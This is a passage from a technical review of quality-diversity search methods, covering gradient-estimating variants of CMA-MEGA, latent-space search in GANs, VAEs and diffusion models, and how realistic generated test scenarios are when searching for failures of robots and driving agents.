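Tjanaka and colleagues tested two versions of CMA-MEGA that replace its exact gradients with estimates. CMA-MEGA (ES) estimates all the gradients with an evolution strategy. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) uses the evolution strategy only for the gradients of the measures, and takes the objective's gradient from a critic trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

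The four tasks used simulated walking robots with policies of about 19,000 to 21,000 weights. The objective mainly rewarded forward speed, and the measures were the ground contact of each foot. Each run evaluated 1 million policies, with one rollout per policy, and used an archive of 1,024 or 1,296 cells. The table gives average QD-scores over five runs, in thousands. ME-ES is an older algorithm that alternates between improving the objective and moving towards new behaviour.

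| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 1,650 | 4,489 | 1,017 | 372 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 1,480 | 4,613 | 1,858 | 1,437 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1,674 | 4,759 | 2,069 | 1,480 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,418 | 4,176 | 1,836 | 448 |
| ME-ES | 540 | 2,297 | 792 | 105 |

The TD3 version's QD-score did not differ significantly from PGA-MAP-Elites' on any task. This is weak evidence that the two are equally good, because there were only five runs and PGA-MAP-Elites had the higher average on every task. Tjanaka and colleagues expect that with more runs, PGA-MAP-Elites would be significantly better on two of the tasks. On Hopper, PGA-MAP-Elites reached a score of 1.5 million after 100,000 evaluations, while the TD3 version needed 400,000. CMA-MEGA (ES) was significantly worse than PGA-MAP-Elites on Hopper and Walker, and was not significantly better than plain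 MAP-Elites on any task.

These results contrast sharply with those for exact gradients, where CMA-MEGA was far ahead on the benchmarks. Tjanaka and colleagues point out that the walking archives are easy to fill. Every algorithm except ME-ES covered at least 96% of the cells, so the remaining challenge was to make each policy walk faster. PGA-MAP-Elites took 5 million gradient steps on the objective, while the CMA-MEGA versions computed only 5,000 objective gradients. They say the CMA-MEGA versions computed so few because they used much of their evaluation budget to estimate the gradients of the measures.

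The budget accounts for only a small part of that difference. Measure gradients took up half of the evaluations, which halved the iterations from 10,000 to 5,000. The remaining factor of 500 arises because PGA-MAP-Elites takes ten steps on each of 50 policies per iteration, while CMA-MEGA computes one gradient for a single policy. Tjanaka and colleagues suggest that CMA-MEGA could also use gradients from a critic, which need no rollouts, to improve its candidates before simulating them.

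The CMA-MEGA versions produced more reliable archives than MAP-Elites. When Tjanaka and colleagues simulated the Hopper policies ten more times, average performance fell below the recorded value by 509 points for MAP-Elites, 274 for the TD3 version and 187 for the ES version. The best MAP-Elites policy had a recorded score of 2,648 but took a few hops and fell over.

### Critics that take the measures into account

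PGA-MAP-Elites struggles when the objective works against variety. Faldor, Chalumeau and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe tasks in which robots should reach many different places using little energy. The best way to save energy is to stand still, so the critic's gradient pulls every policy back towards the start. Their algorithm, DCRL-MAP-Elites, gives the critic a target for the measures and multiplies the reward by

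exp(−‖m − m′‖/L),

where m is the observed behaviour, m′ is the target and L is a length scale. A run that misses the target by L earns only 37% of its reward, so the gradient favours saving energy while still reaching the chosen place. On seven walking tasks, DCRL-MAP-Elites matched or beat all its competitors in QD-score and coverage, including PGA-MAP-Elites.

In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) instead change the measures so that reinforcement learning can estimate their gradients. They replace the share of time a foot spends on the ground with a signal at each time step that is 1 if the foot touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm, PPGA, builds on CMA-MAEGA and the reinforcement-learning method PPO.

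1. Copy the current policy once for the objective and once for each measure.
2. Train each copy with PPO to increase its own quantity, and subtract the original weights. The differences serve as the gradients.
3. Branch. Combine the gradients with random coefficients to create 300 new policies, and simulate each one ten times.
4. Move. Update the distribution of coefficients, use its mean to combine the objective and the measures into one reward, and train the current policy on that reward.

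On a simulated humanoid, PPGA's best policy scored more than four times as high as the best from earlier quality-diversity methods and about the same as one trained with PPO alone. Without the gradients of the measures, PPGA's coverage of a 10 × 10 grid fell from 98.7% to 32.1%, but its best score hardly changed. Batra and colleagues acknowledge that PPGA needs more simulation than methods based on TD3. Just evaluating the 300 policies can take 3 million time steps per iteration.

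They also had to replace CMA-ES, because the versions that used it became unstable during training. They suspect the cause was its rule for adjusting the step size, which assumes that the objective is not very noisy and does not change over time. A failure search with random outcomes and a changing archive could have the same problem.

The newest methods still focus on training policies. *Structure-Conditioned Actor-Critic Branches for Quality-Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each candidate its own critic, recorded experience and network structure, so that candidates learn in different ways. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extends the soft score behind SQUAD to tasks without exact gradients. Its algorithm, RePPO, trains a small population with PPO, without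 an archive, and rewards each policy for moving away from others with similar behaviour.

With 32 policies and 2.05 billion time steps, RePPO had the highest combined score for quality and variety on all four walking tasks, although DCRL-MAP-Elites matched it on one. The score counts only policies that reach a minimum level of performance. Hedayatian and colleagues say archives are still better for covering the whole measure space, which is usually the goal of a failure search.

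### Differentiating a surrogate

A surrogate model is a neural network that predicts the objective and the measures from the scenario parameters. Since the network is differentiable, a search can compute the gradients of its predictions without running the simulator.

Nikolaidis describes two scenario searches that use such gradients. One tests the joystick robot, and the other tests a robot that stamps packages while a person labels them. CMA-MAEGA searches the surrogate for promising scenarios, and the simulator then tests a selection of them.

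A network can predict values well but slopes badly. If its prediction ripples around the true objective by 0.01, with 0.05 between peaks, the slope can be wrong by as much as 1.26, which is more than the length of the gradient in the kitchen example, 1. Simulating the selected scenarios catches false predictions, but it doesn't recover failures that the search missed because of bad slopes.

CMA-MAE can also search the same surrogate without gradients, because predictions are fast enough for it to evaluate a very large number of scenarios. Nikolaidis does not report how much the gradients add to such a search.

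### Crashes, noise and short parameter lists

A critic's gradient applies to actions, so it can improve the policy of another driver or a simulated user that the search controls, but it can't be used on an object such as a stove, which takes no actions. *Stackelberg Driver Model for Continual Policy Improvement in Scenario-Based Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2023) mentions a study in which Wachi used an actor-critic method to train two vehicles to attack a car under test. It also mentions STRIVE, which generates dangerous driving scenarios with gradient-based optimisation. The paper describes neither as a quality-diversity search. A brief search found no study that clearly uses gradient estimates from evolution strategies or a critic in a quality-diversity search for failure scenarios.

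Evolution strategies have an advantage in such searches because they can handle sudden changes in the outcome. They estimate the gradient of the objective averaged over nearby scenarios. If a crash scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, this average is the share of nearby scenarios that end in a crash, which changes gradually even where a single scenario's outcome changes suddenly.

The perturbations still have to reach the boundary between safe scenarios and crashes. If a straight boundary is 0.1 from the current scenario and σ = 0.1, about 16% of the perturbed scenarios cross it. With σ = 0.05, about 2% do, and with σ = 0.02, the value that Tjanaka and colleagues used for policy weights, about one in 3.5 million does.

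Their implementation would also need a check for ties, because it replaces scores with ranks and scales every gradient to the same length. If none of the perturbed scenarios causes a crash, the order of the tied scores is arbitrary, and the search may take a full-sized step in a meaningless direction.

Random outcomes add another error. If the result of a single rollout has standard deviation s, each entry of the estimated gradient has a standard error of about s/(σ√(NR)). For a scenario that crashes half the time, s = 0.5. With σ = 0.1 and 100 rollouts, the error is 0.5 per entry, and 1,000 rollouts reduce it to 0.16. Only the total number of rollouts matters here, so it is normally better to simulate more perturbed scenarios once each than to repeat the same ones. Scenarios that enter the archive still need repeated rollouts.

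Whether estimating gradients is worthwhile probably depends most on the number of parameters. The joystick scenarios had nine. By Hansen's estimate, the covariance matrix for nine parameters depends mainly on about the last 324 evaluations, or nine batches of 36, and CMA-MAE can add any of those scenarios to its archive. An estimated gradient would reduce the search from nine dimensions to three, a small gain for 100 extra rollouts per step. With many measures, there may be no reduction. When Tjanaka and colleagues arranged triangles to resemble pictures of clothing, they had 240 parameters and 784 measures, so CMA-MEGA would have had to learn more coefficients than there were parameters.

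CMA-MAE is therefore the better default for scenarios with a few dozen parameters, especially if each scenario needs many rollouts. Estimating gradients from rollouts becomes more attractive with hundreds or thousands of parameters, such as the height of every point on a terrain, if simulation is fast and random changes barely affect the measures. CMA-MAE's random changes had too little effect on the measures in the linear-projection benchmark with 1,000 parameters, where CMA-MEGA did very well with exact gradients. It is unclear how much of this advantage would remain if the gradients were estimated from 100 perturbations.

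## Searching the latent space of a generative model

Each joystick scenario was described by nine numbers, and almost any choice of them gave a table with bottles that the robot could try to reach. Whole environments are harder to describe this way. A scene from the video game Super Mario Bros. can be a grid of 16 × 56 tiles with 17 possible tile types, which allows about 10¹¹⁰² different scenes. If a search drew every tile at random, the chance of an unbroken row of ground along the bottom would be about one in 10⁶⁹. Nearly every scene would be a jumble of floating blocks, pipes and enemies, and simulating an agent in it would waste time.

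A generative model can keep the search away from most of these scenes. The tester trains a neural network, the generator, to turn a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into a scene that resembles human-made examples. The latent space is the set of all such vectors. The scenario parameters θ are now the latent vector instead of the tiles.

1. Train the generator G on the examples and leave it unchanged from then on.
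2. Propose a latent vector θ, for instance by perturbing an elite.
3. Generate the scenario G(θ).
4. Simulate the agent in it and record the objective and the measures.
5. Place θ in the archive under the usual rule, and return to step 2.

The archive only has to store latent vectors, because the generator can rebuild each scene from its vector. MAP-Elites, CMA-ME and CMA-MAE can all search the latent space without changes.

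### Two kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random vectors into scenes, and the discriminator classifies scenes as real or generated. Training rewards the generator for producing scenes that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the tester keeps only the generator.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an example into a latent vector and a decoder that reconstructs the example from it. Training also pushes the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so the decoder can turn random draws from this distribution into new scenes. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) that generative adversarial networks (GANs) often produce more realistic images than VAEs but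 are harder to train and sometimes learn only a few kinds of output.

MAP-Elites relies on small changes to a latent vector producing similar scenes. Otherwise, a perturbed elite would be no better than a random draw. Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, checked this with a GAN trained on a single Mario level. Adding noise between −0.3 and 0.3 to a latent vector produced scenes that varied but still resembled the original. Very small changes may have no effect, because the program places whichever tile type the generator scores highest at each position.

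### From one target to a whole archive

Researchers first searched latent spaces for a single best output. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) trained a GAN on fingerprints and used CMA-ES to find images that a recognition system would match to as many people as possible. They called the method latent variable evolution. Volz and colleagues applied it to Mario levels, searching a 32-dimensional latent space with up to 1,000 evaluations per search. One of their objectives was the fraction of the level that an agent completed, plus the number of jumps if it reached the end. They also searched for levels with a given share of ground tiles and came close to every target except 20%.

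Each of these searches returns one scene for one target, which the tester has to specify in advance. In *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed latent space illumination, which fills an archive in a single search. One of their grids has 3,926 cells, so a separate search of 1,000 evaluations for each cell would take 3.9 million evaluations. Their searches used 10,000, but most of the cells stayed empty.

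A tester could also try to control the generator directly by conditioning it. During training, the generator receives a label with each example, such as the number of enemies, and the tester can later request a particular number. Fontaine and colleagues point out that the generated scene may not have the requested property, and that every new set of measures requires retraining the generator. Sarkar and Cooper (2021), in *Generating and Blending Game Levels via Quality-Diversity in the Latent Space*, add that conditional models still draw their latent vectors at random. This sampling does not favour scenes with higher objective values.

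Conditioning is especially awkward when a measure, such as the user's apparent rationality, depends on the agent's run. The tester would have to simulate every training example to label it, and do so again whenever a new version of the agent behaved differently.

### The Mario study

Fontaine and colleagues trained a GAN on 15 original Mario levels and searched its 32-dimensional latent space. The objective was the fraction of a scene completed by an A* agent, a planning program that had won the 2009 Mario AI competition. A high objective therefore means that the agent does well, so this was a search for varied, playable scenes and not for failures. They used three sets of measures:

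- Tiles: the number of objects above a certain height, which they call sky tiles, and the number of enemies. The grid has 151 × 26 cells.
- Behaviour: eight yes-or-no questions about the agent's run, such as whether it made a long jump, stomped on an enemy or collected a coin. This gives 256 cells.
- Style: how much the small tile patterns in the scene differ in frequency from those in each of two human-made scenes. The grid has 60 × 60 cells.

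They ran five algorithms 20 times on each set, with 10,000 evaluations per run. In the table, the playable share is the percentage of stored scenes that the agent completed.

| Method | Tiles: coverage | Tiles: playable share | Tiles: QD-score | Behaviour: coverage | Style: coverage | Style: playable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 11.1% | 75.3% | 385 | 8.9% | 12.5% | 40.8% |
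| CMA-ES | 8.0% | 93.0% | 309 | 8.3% | 7.5% | 54.8% |
| MAP-Elites | 19.4% | 78.1% | 693 | 8.8% | 15.5% | 64.4% |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 18.9% | 81.0% | 683 | 8.2% | 15.4% | 66.1% |
| CMA-ME | 21.5% | 76.1% | 777 | 9.4% | 17.4% | 63.7% |

On the tile measures, CMA-ES has the highest share of playable scenes because it optimises only for playability, but it finds few different scenes. Its archive holds about 290 playable scenes, fewer than random sampling (about 330) and CMA-ME (about 640).

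Random sampling covers little of the grid because it draws latent vectors from the distribution used in training, so its scenes mostly have typical numbers of tiles and enemies. Even with a good generator, then, random sampling produces a narrow range of scenarios, as it does with random scenario parameters. CMA-ME's lead over MAP-Elites is much smaller, about two percentage points in coverage and 12% in QD-score.

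Fontaine and colleagues found that the elites had little in common, which is why the line operator made hardly any difference. Elites may be this varied in latent spaces generally. Training fits the generator to produce plausible scenes from anywhere in the distribution, so there is no reason to expect good scenes to cluster in one small region.

All five algorithms did about equally badly on the behaviour measures, filling only 21 to 24 of the 256 cells on average. This is partly because at least 96 cells are impossible to fill, since an agent cannot make a high or long jump without making a jump. More importantly, the agent heads for the right edge as fast as it can and ignores coins and mushrooms. The human-made levels filled only 20 cells, and the agent didn't collect either item in any of them. A tester who chooses measures of the agent's behaviour may run into the same problem, and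 a better search algorithm won't help much if the agent never behaves in the required way.

Fontaine and colleagues also ran two studies to test whether people notice the differences that the measures describe. In the first, 91 people watched videos of the agent playing ten generated scenes and rated how difficult each would be for a human. Scenes with more sky tiles and more enemies got higher ratings. With both measures scaled from 0 to 1, the effect of sky tiles was more than four times as large as that of enemies. They attribute this to the agent, which mostly ignored the enemies. In the second, 86 people rated how similar ten scenes were to the two human-made ones, and the ratings fell as the style measures rose. The participants only watched, so the results are weak evidence of how difficult the scenes are to play.

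Reversing the objective would turn this into a search for failures, but scenes that no agent could complete would then get the highest scores. A tester would first have to repair or exclude those scenes.

### Blending several games

Sarkar and Cooper replaced the GAN with a VAE and trained it on five platform games, one at a time. They also trained one VAE on a mixture of Super Mario Bros., Kid Icarus and Mega Man. The latent space again had 32 dimensions, and each scene was a segment of 16 × 16 tiles. In each generation, MAP-Elites mixed the latent vectors of two elites, perturbed the result and simulated the new segment. Each run lasted 100,000 generations.

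When the measures were the number of solid or decorative tiles and the unevenness of the terrain, coverage ranged from 11.2% for Castlevania to 48.3% for Mega Man. The blend reached 49.6%, and 99.7% of its stored segments were playable. The playability test for the blend was lenient, because a segment passed if any one of three agents, each with the movement rules of one game, could complete it. Sarkar and Cooper ran each experiment once and did not compare MAP-Elites with random sampling, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

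They also recorded which of the three agents completed a segment in each cell. In sparse, even terrain, the Mario and Mega Man agents succeeded and the Kid Icarus agent failed. All three could complete denser segments, but only the Mega Man agent succeeded at the outer edge. A tester could use an archive in the same way to compare several versions of a robot and find the conditions where a new version does worse than the old one.

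### Building large scenes from many latent vectors

These generators produce small scenes of a fixed size. Joining several generated segments can make a larger environment, but the number of parameters then grows quickly. *CPPN2GAN* (Schrum, Volz and Risi, 2020) built Mario levels from ten segments with 30 latent numbers each, or 300 in total. It also built dungeons from The Legend of Zelda on a grid of 100 rooms. Each room needed ten latent numbers and six more for its doors and position in the layout, for a total of 1,600.

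An alternative is to use a second, smaller network that takes a segment's position and returns its latent vector. The search changes this network's structure and weights, while the GAN stays fixed. For a Mario level of three segments, the inputs are −1, 0 and 1. If the network computes a symmetric function, such as a bell curve centred on 0, the first and last segments get the same latent vector and look identical. A periodic function can repeat a segment at regular intervals. The same network can also produce a level of any length if given more positions as input.

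Schrum and colleagues compared both approaches using MAP-Elites, with 30 runs of about 50,000 levels each. The network filled significantly more cells in both games. It found dungeons with every possible number of reachable rooms, whereas the direct search rarely connected many rooms. However, the network's levels repeated the same segments more often. A follow-up, *Hybrid Encoding For Generating Large Scale Game Level Patterns With Local Variations* (2021), therefore starts with the network and later evolves the individual latent vectors. The hybrid matched or outperformed the network alone, depending on the game and the measures. A similar method could generate a test warehouse for a robot with a sensible overall layout and then vary single aisles.

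A learned latent space does not always make a search easier. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) tests two methods that train an autoencoder on the weights of policies in the archive. Neither matched plain MAP-Elites on the Walker task, even when one of them started from pretrained policies. These methods searched for policies rather than scenarios, but the result suggests that compressing the parameters is not enough by itself. The Mario generator also learned from human-made levels, which were already examples of sensible scenes.

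### Diffusion models

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise added to real examples. To create an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps. The search can treat the initial noise as the latent vector, and it can also change the numerical representation of the text prompt. This usually gives it thousands of parameters to search, compared with 32 in the Mario study. The denoising steps must not add fresh random noise, because the same latent vector would then produce a different scenario each time and the archive could not reproduce its elites.

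In *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models*, Janmohamed, Correia and colleagues (2026) ran quality-diversity search in two image generators. They searched for images and did not test an agent. SDXL-Turbo creates an image in one step, and they gave each search 2,000 evaluations. FLUX.1 typically takes 30 to 50 steps, so they allowed only 400. The objective was how well an image matched a prompt, and the measures were 768 numbers from a network trained to reproduce human judgements of similarity.

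The method looks for the changes in the noise that most affect the generator's internal activations. If J is the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the noise, the strongest direction is the unit vector v that maximises ‖Jv‖. The search estimates the three strongest directions and moves a random distance along one of them. If the generator denoises in many steps, the search makes this change partway through, then runs the process backwards to find the initial noise that would have led there. The method needs derivatives of the generator but not of the simulator, so a tester could use it even when the objective and measures have no gradients.

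The results were compared using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones. The distance is lower when the generated images are realistic and varied.

| Way of proposing new images | SDXL-Turbo | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest directions | 81.9 | 137.6 |
| Line operator | 91.5 | 146.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 144.1 |
| Random sampling | 100.1 | 180.0 |

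The new method has the best score on both generators. However, the evaluation budget counts images, not the extra computation needed to find the directions, so the gain at equal computing time may be smaller.

Grid archives did very badly in this study. Of the 64 cells spread through the 768-dimensional measure space, MAP-Elites filled about seven on SDXL-Turbo and CMA-MAE about eight. Janmohamed and colleagues instead used an archive without cells, which scores each image by its average distance to the nearest images that match the prompt better and keeps the 64 highest-scoring images. An image survives if it is unusual or if few similar images are better. They had to set a minimum match with the prompt, because the archive otherwise kept images that were unusual only because they were wrong, such as a live turkey for the prompt "roast turkey".

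The new archive held about 63 images on average, but this number cannot be compared with grid coverage. Random sampling also filled 58 of the 64 places in an archive of this kind. The comparison may also be unfair to CMA-MAE, because its initial step size was 0.5, five times the value that worked best for CMA-ES in the same latent space, and many of its images were corrupted. A tester who has chosen two or three measures could still use an ordinary grid.

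Denoising also takes time. In the Mario study, a run took about seven hours, or 2.5 seconds per evaluation. A diffusion model that needed three seconds per scene would more than double that time, but would add only 5% to a simulation that takes one minute. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists high computing demands among the common limitations.

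Maryam and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for images that a classifier would mislabel, and stopped at the first success instead of filling an archive. They found that the best generator depends on the images. VAEs were good enough for handwritten digits, but on more complex photographs, diffusion models produced up to 80% more images that were valid and still showed the intended object.

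### Diffusion models for dangerous driving scenes

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used quality-diversity search in a diffusion model to test an agent. Driving researchers use diffusion models to create dangerous traffic, but they mostly change how the model samples or what it has learned.

One approach, guidance, nudges each denoising step towards a chosen goal, such as a near-collision. *LD-Scene* (2025) applies diffusion to the latent vectors of a VAE taken from the gradient-based method STRIVE. STRIVE optimises scenarios in that latent space, according to *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026). The VAE's decoder moves each vehicle according to a simple model of steering, which rules out sideways jumps. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) also uses guidance, then selects samples that pass physical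 feasibility checks.

*Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) instead retrains the generator. The diffusion model first learns to create realistic scenes and to insert an extra vehicle into them. A driving policy then controls all the vehicles in simulation, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for placing the extra vehicle where it leads to danger. After training, the tester can sample new scenes without further search. But the tester can't request one dangerous scene for each combination of traffic density and speed, as an archive would provide, and a different driving policy might require training the generator again.

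## What a learned generator makes realistic and what it leaves out

Researchers often call a generated scenario realistic without specifying whether they mean valid, typical or likely. A valid scenario can exist, a typical one resembles the training examples, and a likely one occurs in deployment at a known rate. A kitchen with its stove ten metres from the sink is valid but not typical. A kitchen that is typical of the training data may still be rare in the homes where the robot will work.

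### Which property a generator supplies

A generator learns to produce typical scenes, and most of them are valid because its training examples were, but validity is not guaranteed. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) examined five tools that create test images for classifiers, two of which search the latent space of a generative model. They count an image as valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the classifier's categories. By this definition, an image of a car is invalid for an animal classifier, but a crudely edited photograph of a dog can be valid even if it looks unrealistic.

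Automated checks accepted 84% of the images, and their results matched the judgments of human assessors 78% of the time. Some valid images no longer belonged to their original category. If a search changes a 9 into something that people read as a 4, a classifier that answers 4 is right, but the search wrongly records a failure.

In driving tests, the equivalent of a false failure is a crash that no driver could have avoided. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, count a crash as valid only if the other car left a safe gap when it cut in or braked. Suppose the car under test drives at 30 metres per second, another car cuts in at 25, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres, the safe gap is

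(30² − 25²)/(2 × 5) + 30 × 0.2 + 5 = 38.5 metres.

A crash after a reckless cut-in at 20 metres does not count, because it shows little about the car under test. Such cut-ins can still happen on real roads. A generator trained on real traffic has no rule excluding them and may reproduce them.

The frequencies a generator learns depend on how someone collected the training data, so they don't show how likely a scene is in the real world. If a tester photographs 50 kitchens and deliberately includes ten with a distant stove, about 20% of the generated kitchens will have one, even if only 2% of real homes do. The density of a latent vector doesn't show how common its scene is either, because many different vectors can produce nearly the same scene. A quality-diversity search also ignores these frequencies when it looks for one scenario per cell.

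### Keeping the search near the data

A search can also leave the region where the generator produces typical scenes. If the latent vectors in training came from a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, nearly all of them had a length close to √d. For d = 512, that is 22.6, and lengths rarely differ from it by more than 2. Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to such a vector a hundred times doubles its expected squared length, so its length grows to about 32. Unless selection prevents it, MAP-Elites will therefore drift into regions that the generator was not trained on.

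Fontaine and Nikolaidis encountered this drift in their 2021 search for faces, where small changes to the settings led to unrealistic images. They suggested confining the search to a sphere of radius √d. Maryam and colleagues instead kept each latent number between the lowest and highest values seen in training. This restriction is looser because many numbers can be extreme at once. With 512 numbers between −3 and 3, a vector can be up to about 68 long, three times the typical length.

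Fontaine and Nikolaidis set the penalty in the StyleGAN2 search for pictures of Tom Cruise by generating 10,000 random latent vectors and calculating their mean and spread. They subtracted a penalty from the objective value of any vector outside the normal range. The table gives the QD-score per cell and the average objective value of an elite, which is the QD-score divided by coverage.

| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Average elite |
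|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 4.5% | −937 | −20,900 |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 8.8% | −237 | −2,700 |
| CMA-MEGA | 14.9% | 9.2 | 62 |
| CMA-MAEGA | 18.6% | 11.5 | 62 |

MAP-Elites scored worse than an empty archive, which would have scored 0. The penalty did not keep the elites near the data, because MAP-Elites accepts any scenario into an empty cell, however low its objective value. The two gradient-based methods did better partly because the objective includes the penalty, whose gradient points back towards typical vectors. A tester using MAP-Elites could make the penalty more effective by rejecting scenarios below a minimum objective value.

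Restarts limit how far a single search can drift. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis generated sample pictures with the older StyleGAN, they restarted CMA-MAE and CMA-MAEGA every 50 iterations. But a restart begins from a stored elite, so it helps little if that elite has already drifted. Frequent restarts also leave the gradual thresholds less time to work. They think this is why CMA-MAEGA did no better than CMA-MEGA on StyleGAN but beat it on StyleGAN2, where the penalty made most restarts unnecessary.

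The choice of measures can encourage drift too. If a measure is how well an image matches "a small child", the search has to find poor matches as well as good ones, and a distorted image is a poor match for almost anything. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore switched to the difference between how well an image matches a small child and how well it matches an elderly person.

Truncation pulls every latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

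w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 0.6, each vector moves 40% of the way to the average. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this in a search for images that a classifier gets wrong. They aimed for 25 such images per setting, which people then checked for validity. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between the valid images.

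| Images | Valid, no truncation | Valid, ψ = 0.6 | Diversity, no truncation | Diversity, ψ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 0.194 | 0.152 |
| Clothing | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.240 | 0.166 |
| Small colour photographs | 13 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 0.424 | 0.383 |

Truncation clearly helped with the digits, where many images had been invalid, but it made the images more alike in all three cases. This is a particular drawback for a quality-diversity search, which usually requires unusual scenarios to fill the outer cells of its archive.

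### Failures outside the generator's range

Staying near the data also limits which failures a search can find. Suppose a tester trains a generator on 100 kitchen scenes. In 50 of them the stove is near and the pot is full, and in the other 50 the stove is far and the pot is empty. Let d be the distance to the stove and w the amount of water, both between 0 and 1. A generator with one latent number θ, also between 0 and 1, can reproduce all the examples with

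d = θ and w = 1 − θ.

Suppose the arm drops the pot whenever d + w is greater than 1.5. Every generated scene has d + w = 1, so the arm never fails, however long the search runs.

| | Empty pot | Full pot |
|---|---|---|
| Near stove | Cell stays empty; the arm would cope | Cell filled; the arm copes |
| Far stove | Cell filled; the arm copes | Cell stays empty; the arm would drop the pot |

The two empty cells look the same in the archive, although one would contain the accident and the other is harmless. If the tester had drawn d and w directly at random, one scene in eight would have caused the accident.

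A generator with more latent numbers might learn to vary the distance and the water separately. It could then produce the missing combination even though the training data contained no example of it.

### How far learned representations limit diversity

In *Expressivity of Parameterized and Data-driven Representations in Quality Diversity Search*, Hagg, Berns and colleagues (2021) tested VAEs on examples withheld from training. They used simple two-dimensional shapes, with no agent or simulator. Each full data set had 256 versions of one shape, in 16 sizes and 16 rotations. They trained a VAE on some of the versions and measured how accurately it reproduced the rest, for 15 combinations of shape and latent-space size.

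The error was lowest for a VAE trained on the full set, higher for versions withheld from the middle of the range, and highest when all the versions at one end were missing. The VAE still placed the shapes it could not reproduce at sensible distances from the others in its latent space.

In the second experiment, each shape was a smooth curve connecting eight points, whose positions were set by 16 numbers. Hagg and colleagues generated 512 random shapes and trained a VAE on images of them. They then used the same quality-diversity algorithm to search the 16 numbers and, separately, the VAE's latent space. Each search evaluated about 33,000 shapes and kept 512. Both searches optimized for symmetry and used the VAE to measure how similar two shapes were. The researchers tried 8, 16 and 32 latent dimensions and repeated each search ten times.

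Searching the 16 parameters directly gave significantly more diverse shapes than searching the latent space, whatever the latent space's size, while the latent search found more symmetrical shapes. The gap in diversity remained even with 32 latent dimensions, twice the number of original parameters, so the number of dimensions was not the main limit. Hagg and colleagues plotted the results but did not state the size of the gap. They recommend searching explicit parameters whenever these are available and using a VAE mainly to compare solutions.

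This advice may not apply to every scenario search. Any setting of the 16 numbers produced a connected shape, so the direct search wasted no evaluations on invalid shapes, whereas a direct search of Mario's tiles would waste most of its evaluations on invalid levels. The VAE also had only 512 training images, and Hagg and colleagues did not test GANs or diffusion models. Newer generators have similar trouble with rare cases, though. In their survey of driving tests, Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common limitations.

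### How to read an empty cell

With a learned generator, there are at least four reasons why a cell might stay empty.

| Reason | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario has these measures | The planar arm can reach only 80.2% of its grid | Work out the limits from geometry or logic |
| The agent never behaves this way | The Mario agent ignored coins | Simulate a hand-built scene that invites the behaviour |
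| The generator cannot produce the scene | Far stove and full pot | Build the scene by hand and see whether the generator can reproduce it |
| The search missed the scene | A region that few latent vectors lead to | If the generator can reproduce the scene, restart the search from its latent vector |

A tester using a VAE can run a hand-built scene through the encoder and decoder and compare the result with the original, while a tester using a GAN has to search for the latent vector whose output is closest to the scene. Fontaine and Nikolaidis make a similar distinction for faces, where a model may be able to generate a certain type of face even though its latent space makes a search less likely to find it.

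Simulating the hand-built scene is often the most useful check. If the scene's measures match the cell, the scene fills it, and the simulation shows whether the agent fails there. Until then, the empty cell is not evidence that the agent is safe under those conditions.

### Sampling failures by their likelihood

Another approach trains a generator on the agent's own failures and uses an explicit assumption about what is likely. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, describe each disturbance x, such as a sequence of sensor errors, by its probability density p(x). The target distribution is

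p(x | failure) ∝ p(x) if x causes a failure, and 0 otherwise.

Small errors are more probable than large ones, so a failure that needs only small errors appears more often among the samples.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a simulated car at a four-way intersection. A second vehicle approaches from one of four directions, and the car observes the other vehicle's position and speed with random errors.

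1. Draw error sequences from the assumed noise distribution, simulate them and train a diffusion model on the results.
2. Use the model to generate sequences that should bring the vehicles closer together, and simulate those.
3. Set a new cutoff at the closest 10% of these runs.
4. Retrain the model on all stored runs below the cutoff. Return to step 2 until the cutoff reaches zero, which means a collision, or stops falling.

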